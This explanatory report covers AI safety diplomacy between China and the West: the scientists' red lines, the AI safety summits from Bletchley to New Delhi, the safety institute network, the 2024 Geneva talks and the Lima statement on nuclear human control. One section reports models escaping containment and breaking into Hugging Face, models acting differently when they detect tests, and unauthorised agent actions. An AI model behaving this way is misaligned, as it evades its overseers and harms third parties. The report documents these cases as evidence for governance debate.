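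The shared framing also has limited reach among governments. In June 2026, the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned of AI-assisted attacks by adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Financial News' *Five Eyes Warns of AI-Armed Cyberattacks Within Months* (2026).

### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers can also cooperate without telling governments what to forbid. In May 2025, contributors from Tsinghua and Western institutions published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference in Singapore and builds on the International AI Safety Report. It lists unsolved research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. The list is organised around "defence in depth", the principle of having several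 layers of protection in case one fails.

The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has separate sections on loss of control and on secure facilities for evaluating models. Its contributors included people from CAICT, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which appears on none of the first four IDAIS lists. A research agenda commits nobody to stop a project, so it is easier for a company to support but cannot replace the agreements that the IDAIS signatories wanted.

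### Who took up the proposals

Zhang Ya-Qin made the largest claim for the dialogues' influence. The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, "including China", have used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, but he did not name a policy. No government is known to have written the Beijing list into law, and no major developer is known to have committed a third of its research budget to safety.

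Chinese officials use similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that campaigns on extreme AI risk, includes a statement that humanity must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for keeping AI under human control and warns of threats to critical infrastructure from frontier AI. These aims are consistent with what the scientists asked for, but they are so general that officials could have arrived at them without the scientists.

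The clearest parallel to the dialogues' proposals is a framework for managing severe risks that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception, among other dangers. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which proposed much the same two levels. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested "yellow lines" and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, and the Venice signatories said they were building on companies' existing policies, so the ideas probably moved in both directions. The laboratory and Concordia AI tested 18 models against the framework's thresholds.

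Chinese companies made a weaker commitment. Seventeen signed voluntary safety pledges in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025, when CAICT and its partners released the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The new version added promises to prevent frontier risks and to cooperate internationally. Concordia AI found that the framework did not define those risks and that the companies' disclosures were fairly generic. The pledge also covers red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. China Media Project warns that the related Chinese standards use such tests partly to enforce the Party's control of information.

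Signatories have gained access to politicians in both China and the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed in Shanghai, met the city's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science during his 2025 visit. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who also signed in Shanghai, spoke at an event on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026)).

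### How close current models are to the red lines

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Sky News, *Tech companies write open letter calling for collective action*, 2026). *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) refers to breaches at several organisations. The models could evidently carry out an intrusion that nobody had ordered. They crossed the Beijing line only if the damage they did or could have done amounted to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the signatories gave no figure for this.

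The London signatories came close to saying that models had crossed their own line on weapons. They cited controlled studies in which AI gave substantial help with virology protocols compared with internet access alone, and noted that by mid-2025 it could help non-experts with some laboratory steps. Writing a protocol still falls short of designing a weapon, but the Beijing text gives no way to measure how far short.

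Models also show some of the behaviour that the line on deception forbids. BISI's summary of the scientific assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. To cross the line, a model would have to do this consistently and in a way that misled its overseers about the other dangers. There is less evidence of power seeking. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by the Tsinghua scholar Dong, cites 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in British tests, but an unauthorised action is not necessarily a bid for power. On self-improvement, Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. That was a forecast, and the Hugging Face break-in did not by itself involve a model copying or improving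 itself.

### Vague wording and familiar names

Futurism, a technology news site, called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks themselves. DailyAI doubted that the Beijing "wish list" was realistic in *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). The lines are difficult to apply to actual incidents, which supports the charge of vagueness. Other experts have also had trouble being specific. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants at a 2025 roundtable in Athens also raised loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as subjects for red lines, but did not reach full consensus on specific ones.

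The signatories never presented the list of red lines as finished. In Beijing they called for ways to make the lines measurable before models came near them, and in Venice they acknowledged that the lines needed more scientific agreement. The London text is more specific and includes requests that a ministry could act on, partly because it leaves out the questions that are hardest to word precisely.

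The criticism that participants are self-selected is harder to answer. The same four founders convened the meetings, and many names recur. About thirty people signed in Venice, and six of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and is a prominent sceptic of existential risk from AI, is on none of the first four lists. Silicon UK quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended in Beijing, on the "remarkable agreement" there, but people who already share a concern are more likely to agree.

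Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, defends the group as "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside and can counter the companies and governments racing to build it. But some signatories run or work for AI companies, and Fu Ying is a diplomat. Still, the dialogues were best suited to testing whether well-connected people in both countries would sign the same detailed text about losing control of AI, which did not require a representative sample of scientists. People from both countries signed publicly, and some of the Chinese signatories advise the state or work for its think tanks.

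## China at the Bletchley summit, the later summits and in talks with Europe

On 1 November 2023, the day after the scientists published their Ditchley statement, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park, north of London, for the first AI Safety Summit. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and has taken part in all three summits since, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But China, the United States and Britain all backed the main text at only two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi, and both texts require little of governments.

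### Britain's decision to invite China

In September 2023 an MP asked what the invitation to China might mean for national security. Ministers replied in October in a written answer, *China* (UK Parliament, 2023), that Britain would protect its institutions, work with its partners and engage with China where this served the national interest. They added that Britain could not keep the public safe from AI while leaving out one of the leading AI nations. A week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that no strategy could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

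The dangers he listed included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, in the most unlikely cases, a complete loss of control over AI. A Chinese model could cause any of these in Britain whatever British law required. This was a strong argument for having China at the summit, but it left open how much of the summit China should attend.

Some in Sunak's own party wanted him to withdraw China's invitation. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by it. She warned that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and said no reasonable person expected China to keep its word at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. But Bob Seely, another of the party's critics of China, called the invitation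 "broadly good news", though he saw a risk that Beijing would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way. A commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), counted China's participation among the most controversial questions about the summit.

Japan also had doubts. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a Nikkei report that Tokyo thought China should not join top-level discussions until the G7 group of rich democracies had reached some consensus on AI. The G7 had begun work on generative AI that May, under Japanese leadership. Global Times attributed the objection to Tokyo's wish for status.

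Beijing disliked the prospect of a partial invitation. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, blamed "anti-China forces" in London. Britain nevertheless reserved part of the programme for countries it considered like-minded. Ministers were unsure until the last days before the summit whether China would attend.

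### The two days at Bletchley Park

Wu spoke at the opening session, on the same stage as Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department had tightened controls on chip sales to China two weeks earlier. He promised that China would work with other governments to manage the risks of AI and insisted that humans must control the technology, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

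He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have a right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at an American think tank on military affairs, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip controls (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). Chinese developers benefited from open release, but some Western experts were by then moving away from it because they feared misuse.

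The two governments stressed different things afterwards. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the state news agency's account of the first day, reported that the delegation had called for developing countries to have more say, promoted China's new Global AI Governance Initiative and planned bilateral talks with "relevant countries". It did not mention the Bletchley Declaration. In his closing speech, published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak cited China's signature to argue that his critics were wrong, both those who had said Britain should not invite China and those who had said it would never get an agreement.

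Accounts of the second day conflict more directly. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The next day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), his ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting. A British spokesperson would not comment. Reuters suggested several reasons for the silence: Britain may have wanted to show a united front, China had not backed that day's agreement on testing, and Wu was junior to the other guests.

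Both accounts could be accurate. Forrest and Devlin reported beforehand that Sunak would hold a small meeting on the second day while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, led separate talks among ministers. Wu may have attended the ministers' talks but not Sunak's meeting with leaders. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this reading because it describes the next summit as having the same invitation list, with China only at the ministerial meeting.

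The leaders' meeting produced the more practical result, an agreement among ten countries, the European Union and ten companies to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. The governments planned to ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after release, to develop common methods, and to share results where they could do so safely. The tests would cover national security, and governments would cooperate with others that had "aligned interests". None of the companies was Chinese, and China's ministry declined to explain why the country had not joined. Beijing would probably have gained little by endorsing the plan, since the other participants were unlikely to share test results with it.

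### What the Bletchley Declaration commits governments to

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is most specific about the dangers. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to keep the systems in line with their intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Because *anquan* is a broad word, other governments learned more from China signing a text that spelled out these dangers than they would have from a general Chinese endorsement of AI safety.

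The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies to address them, and to meet again in 2024. They accepted that national policies might differ with circumstances and legal systems, and promised to collaborate only "as appropriate". They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but merely encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities.

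The Bletchley Declaration sets no threshold at which a developer must stop and no procedure for dealing with a government that ignores it. No signatory has to test a model or let anyone else test one. The declaration omits military AI, which Chinese and American experts had been discussing since 2019, and the main requests in the Ditchley statement, such as compulsory registration of powerful models.

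A signatory would have trouble breaking the declaration, so Truss's prediction that China would not comply was somewhat beside the point. But this also makes Sunak's success less significant, because signing committed Beijing to almost nothing. The signature is weak evidence of what China would accept in an agreement that restricted its companies.

The experts Henshall interviewed differed on how much to expect. Drexel thought that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together at Bletchley was overlooking the chip controls, which he compared to economic war. He added that American diplomats often complained that China used shared problems such as climate change as leverage in the wider rivalry. Joining safety discussions might also give China time to develop its own AI. But Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that the United States and the Soviet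 Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. His example shows that rivals can make such agreements, though the nuclear one gave states specific duties, which Bletchley did not.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The table shows which of the three governments backed the main text that was open to all the countries at each summit.

| Summit | Text | China | United States | Britain |
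|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leaders and ministers again met separately in Seoul, a week after the first US-China government talks on AI in Geneva. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not attend the leaders' session. It attended the ministers' meeting in person but is not among the 27 countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

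The ministers in Seoul went further than the Bletchley signatories. They agreed to work on guidelines for testing and on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China was not on the list of countries that agreed, although Chinese scientists had asked for this sort of work in Beijing two months earlier. Its absence does not prove that the Chinese government objected to the contents, since Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and were not on the Seoul list.

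The positions had reversed by the Paris summit, where China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain refused. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to access, jobs and the environment. China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier much more senior than Wu. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

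Their objections differed, and only Britain objected that the statement did too little about security. China's signature in Paris is therefore not good evidence that it had become keener than Britain on frontier safety. The statement emphasised inclusion and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, which was close to what Wu had asked for at Bletchley.

Open release came up again in Paris, where Fu Ying discussed it with Yoshua Bengio. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she says that open-source AI, despite its risks, helps people find and repair flaws, and that the secrecy of some large companies' models is more worrying. Bengio answered that bad actors could misuse open-source models, but conceded that openness made problems easier to spot. Both can be right, since outsiders can study a model they have downloaded, but its developer can no longer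 recall it.

At the New Delhi summit, all three governments once again endorsed a common declaration. The Indian hosts called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration is voluntary, and the United States endorsed it even though the American delegate rejected global governance of AI at the summit, which suggests that the declaration demands little. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

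China joined the three broader texts but not the two that dealt with thresholds or testing, perhaps because it was wary of outside scrutiny. However, Britain had reserved the testing agreement for its allies, so only the Seoul ministers' statement gives any real indication of how Beijing would respond to a more specific text.

### Chinese companies and the Seoul commitments

At Seoul, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI went further than the Chinese government and joined 15 other companies in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its chief executive had signed the scientists' list of red lines that March. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they assess the risks of their most capable models and when they would hold a model back. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently, according to the UK government.

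MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the change on 7 February. The list then included three Chinese companies, but not Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent or DeepSeek, so the commitments covered only part of China's frontier development.

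The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides for itself what risk is too high. A company that publishes no framework faces little more than criticism. But outsiders can compare a published framework with the company's later behaviour, and the Bletchley Declaration offers no such basis for judging governments. Zhipu probably also gained some commercial benefit from being listed with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as a responsible developer.

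### A shared scientific report

Before the summit, Sunak had proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess the evidence on global warming for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a smaller version, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it, as the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) sets out. Bengio's team published an interim edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report for the Seoul summit, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

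Independent researchers write the report, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it. China's panel member for the first full edition was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the Ditchley signatories. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the founders of the scientists' dialogues, were among the senior advisers. Advisers comment on drafts but do not have to endorse every finding, so the involvement of these Chinese experts does not show that Beijing accepts the conclusions.

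The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments to take part, since a Chinese official can accept a finding about cyberattacks without accepting a Western proposal to prevent them. The report has been of some practical use in talks between China and the West, as Xiao's grouping of the risks and the Singapore Consensus draw on it. Both show people in China and the West starting from the same account of the evidence, though neither shows a government changing its policy.

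### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Sunak announced Britain's in his speech before Bletchley, and the United States announced its own during the summit. Zeng Yi, who chaired a roundtable there on unpredictable advances in AI, thought every country should have one, but said this would not be enough unless the institutes worked together in an international network, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

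Governments did create a network, but without China. Its founding text is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), backed by the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed at Bletchley six months earlier to cooperate on testing. China's exclusion therefore dates back to the Bletchley leaders' meeting on 2 November 2023, when it was not on the guest list.

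The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and have jointly tested the same models to see whether different institutes get similar results. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

Keeping China out of the network has a practical justification. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and sharing detailed results risks the leaks that worried Guest and Williams. But an agreement with China would need common test methods. If the network's members settle these alone, Chinese developers may later have to accept standards they had no part in writing, or use different ones. Singapore offers a partial solution because it belongs to the network and also hosts the conference behind the Singapore Consensus,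 where Chinese and Western researchers work on some of the same questions.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

When the network was founded, China had no institute to join it. In February 2025 it presented something like one in Paris, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment attributes its creation to well-connected Chinese experts who wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and also fit domestic politics, where economic growth took priority over AI safety. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before safety.

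CnAISDA is more accurately described as a research network. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. Several of its leading figures also take part in the scientists' dialogues. Its members do their own research and testing, and CnAISDA mainly represents them in discussions with foreign counterparts.

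CnAISDA has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a Chinese company hand over a model for testing or stop a release. Authority over companies stays with regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration. Britain's institute cannot block a release either, and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. But it is part of a government department, with its own budget and technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release. A foreign institute that reached an understanding with CnAISDA would be dealing with respected experts who could advise the Chinese government but not make commitments on its behalf.

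Carnegie sees promise in the arrangement because it gives more influence to experts who seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and want common international standards. It also gives foreign governments a single point of contact for questions about AI safety in China.

### European governments and Beijing

France has the most explicit agreement on AI with China. During Xi Jinping's visit to Paris in May 2024, the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance, supporting safe AI and international cooperation. France invited China to the Paris summit, and China invited France to that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The declaration did not create a body to continue the work or a way to exchange test results. It did help prepare for China's participation in the Paris summit, where China signed the summit statement but the United States and Britain did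 not.

The EU has talked to China about AI through a broader channel, the High-Level Digital Dialogue. At its September 2023 meeting in Beijing, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, and Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who later attended the Paris summit, also discussed data flows, online platforms and product safety. European firms and regulators have immediate complaints about these other subjects, which leaves less time for frontier risk.

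In October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Britain should cooperate directly with China on AI safety. Britain had created the first AI safety institute, hosted the first summit and funded the first scientific report, so it had expertise and some standing to bring countries together. The two countries also shared an interest in preventing certain failures, since no government wants a powerful AI system to lie to its developers, least of all inside its own armed forces or power grid.

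Britain's expertise depends partly on American companies. Sunak boasted in 2023 that leading developers had given Britain "privileged access to their models", and the companies might withdraw that access if they thought that what British testers learned could reach a Chinese rival. British officials could still discuss published methods, past accidents and how to organise an emergency response with China, but joint tests of the newest American models would be much harder to offer.

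## The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, that their governments would hold talks on AI. They met in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and Chinese officials usually call the results the San Francisco consensus. The agreement led to a single day of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima that November, where they also agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

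### The promise at Woodside

The American and Chinese governments' summaries of the 2023 summit between Biden and Xi describe the AI talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks among areas for cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs, without mentioning risk or safety. Xi also complained at the meeting that American export controls deprived the Chinese people of their right to development.

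The two governments had therefore promised slightly different things. Washington wanted to discuss dangers, while Beijing wanted cooperation and had already raised the chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that nobody had explained the format or scope of the talks.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that the Chinese leaders were sincere. He says in the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

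### Seven hours in Geneva

Wang and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed to hold the first formal talks when they met in Beijing in April 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). A few days before the talks, American officials told reporters not to expect much. They said the two sides would exchange initial thoughts on the technical risks of advanced systems and describe what each was doing about them at home. The two sides would not issue a joint statement or cooperate on frontier research, and the United States would not negotiate over its "technology protection policies" (Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024)).

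At the Geneva talks, the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology exports and proposed joint research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans had rejected both before the talks began, which ruled out most of what Beijing wanted.

The talks took place in a hotel on 14 May and lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* points out the mismatch between the American leads, who worked on technology,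 and Yang, who worked on relations with the United States.

The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from the four agencies that regularly take part in AI talks, as well as from the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry, so the delegates were poorly placed to settle anything about weapons.

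The two governments published separate readouts the next day. The American readout is the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Geopolitechs reproduced the Chinese readout in Chinese and English. The Chinese government's website also has an English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
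|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Aim for the technology | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus | United Nations as the main channel |
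| Points of agreement | None listed | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will carry out the San Francisco consensus |
| Further contact | The United States sees a need for open lines of communication | China is ready to communicate with other countries, including the United States |

Some of these differences are only in wording. A system that is safe, secure and trustworthy is probably beneficial too, and both governments wanted poorer countries to share in the gains from AI. More seriously, the American text left out China's protest about technology restrictions, and the Chinese text left out the American accusation that China was misusing AI.

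The Americans did not explain what misuse they meant. The Associated Press report in The Independent mentioned China's surveillance system, which uses AI to help track citizens, but as background from the reporters, not as a statement by the delegation. The Chinese protest was clearer about its target, though its English wording varies. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, for the Associated Press, has "restrictions and pressure", while the Chinese government's site has "restrictions and repression". The Chinese term, 打压 (*daya*), means to hold someone down, so "repression" is closer.

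### Why the delegations did not meet again

Four people who attended the talks told The Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Singer (2026) similarly writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that the idea of trading "chips for safety", or loosening the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, and he thinks it should be rejected again.

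The article *MAD problem* goes further, citing people familiar with the talks who said that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted the controls. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. According to the Chinese readout, both sides presented their views on the risks, and The Japan Times reported that both stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Most likely the Chinese delegates spoke about safety in general terms and would not go into detail while the controls stayed in place.

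The Chinese delegation has been described as foreign-policy experts, but it included three bodies that deal directly with AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the science and industry ministries. The Foreign Ministry was in charge. Neither Beijing's list of participants nor Washington's mentions outside scientists. Some of China's best-known computer scientists had signed the Beijing red lines on loss of control only two months earlier, and they would have found it harder to dismiss the subject as academic.

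American participants disagree about how to interpret the Chinese reaction. Sullivan thinks it was mostly genuine. In his view, China's leaders cared more about using AI in factories and services than about building artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, so its extreme risks seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was either uninterested in general intelligence or ignorant of its risks. He told The Times that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

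The disagreement affects what a second round could have achieved. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger might have changed Chinese minds. He says Beijing's sense of urgency had risen by 2026. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegates understood the danger well enough and were bargaining. More briefings on the technology would then have made little difference, because Washington was not offering what they wanted.

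The fullest first-hand accounts are American, so evidence of the Chinese view comes mainly from official texts and people who follow Chinese opinion. According to Project Syndicate, many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American approach as disingenuous, or as a way to lock China into second place. The export controls were already hurting Chinese companies, while the risks the Americans wanted to discuss seemed distant. To Beijing, safety talks that left out the controls addressed only American concerns. This was a reasonable complaint about the agenda, though Washington had never offered to negotiate on chips.

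Neither government formally ended the dialogue. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, said Washington wanted to continue, and suggested that the two sides compare how they align frontier systems with human values. In August Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing. According to the Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* attributes the announcement to Beijing. A Chinese scholar, Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, called the first round a good beginning and treated the second as settled. However, the readout gave no date, and the American election was ten weeks away.

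Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but they favoured a much more hands-off approach to AI and did not seem particularly interested. Both governments therefore share responsibility for the talks lapsing. In the summer of 2024 Beijing was in no hurry, and Washington had little to offer it. From January 2025 the new American administration did not want the talks, so China's willingness made little difference.

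### How the nuclear statement came about

The nuclear statement had a longer history than the Geneva talks. In a speech earlier in Biden's presidency, Sullivan said the White House would seek a global accord barring AI programs from ever authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). By the spring of 2024 the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match American declarations on the subject. Sullivan writes that the agreement with China took more than a year to negotiate, so the effort began around the time of Woodside or earlier.

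Sullivan gives two reasons for Beijing's resistance. The first was a general suspicion of American proposals to reduce risk. He told The Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. The second was Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing to it with Washington, China would openly break with its closest major partner's position while the United States was criticising Chinese support for Russia's defence industry.

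China had apparently refused such language weeks earlier. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that Beijing had declined to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that autumn (not the AI summit held there in May). The reporter described the text as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not dispute the point. Asked what had changed, he said only that the two countries had no such agreement at Woodside and now did, and he referred the reporter to Beijing for an explanation.

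The Chinese texts from Lima do not explain the concession either. They stress a smooth transition to the next American president, and a small agreement with the outgoing one might have helped show that relations were in order. This is a guess, but it fits the timing, since China had withheld the concession for more than a year and then made it two months before Biden left office.

### The wording in the readouts

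According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they did not sign a joint document. They stressed that military AI requires careful thought about the risks and "prudent and responsible" development. The readout also mentions the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety.

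China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two texts the same morning. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), contains the nuclear sentence in almost the same words as the American text, but omits military AI in general and the risks of AI systems. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), issued by a spokesperson a few hours later, includes both points in wording close to the American text. Beijing had accepted the sentence on military AI but given it less prominence, so someone who read only the first text might wrongly conclude that Beijing had rejected it.

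The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI in any of these versions. It appears among the results on AI, and Sullivan explained it to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. Taken literally, it would also rule out a much simpler machine, such as an automatic trigger that launches missiles whenever certain sensors go silent.

### What the statement leaves out

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, computers, communication links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. It has to ensure that the weapons work when an authorized leader orders their use, and that nobody can use them otherwise. Within this system, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

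The 2024 statement calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Early warning comes before that decision, so the statement still allows AI to sort real missiles from false alarms. The Brookings-Tsinghua experts' version of the principle had the same gap. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants to close it by examining nuclear command one step at a time.

The statement also doesn't cover software that advises the leader. Suppose a program estimates that incoming missiles will destroy most of a country's own missiles within ten minutes, then ranks three possible responses and recommends the first. The president who approves it has made the decision, but he had no time to check the estimate and saw none of the options the program left out. Neither government said how much time or information a person needs for a decision to count as being under "human control."

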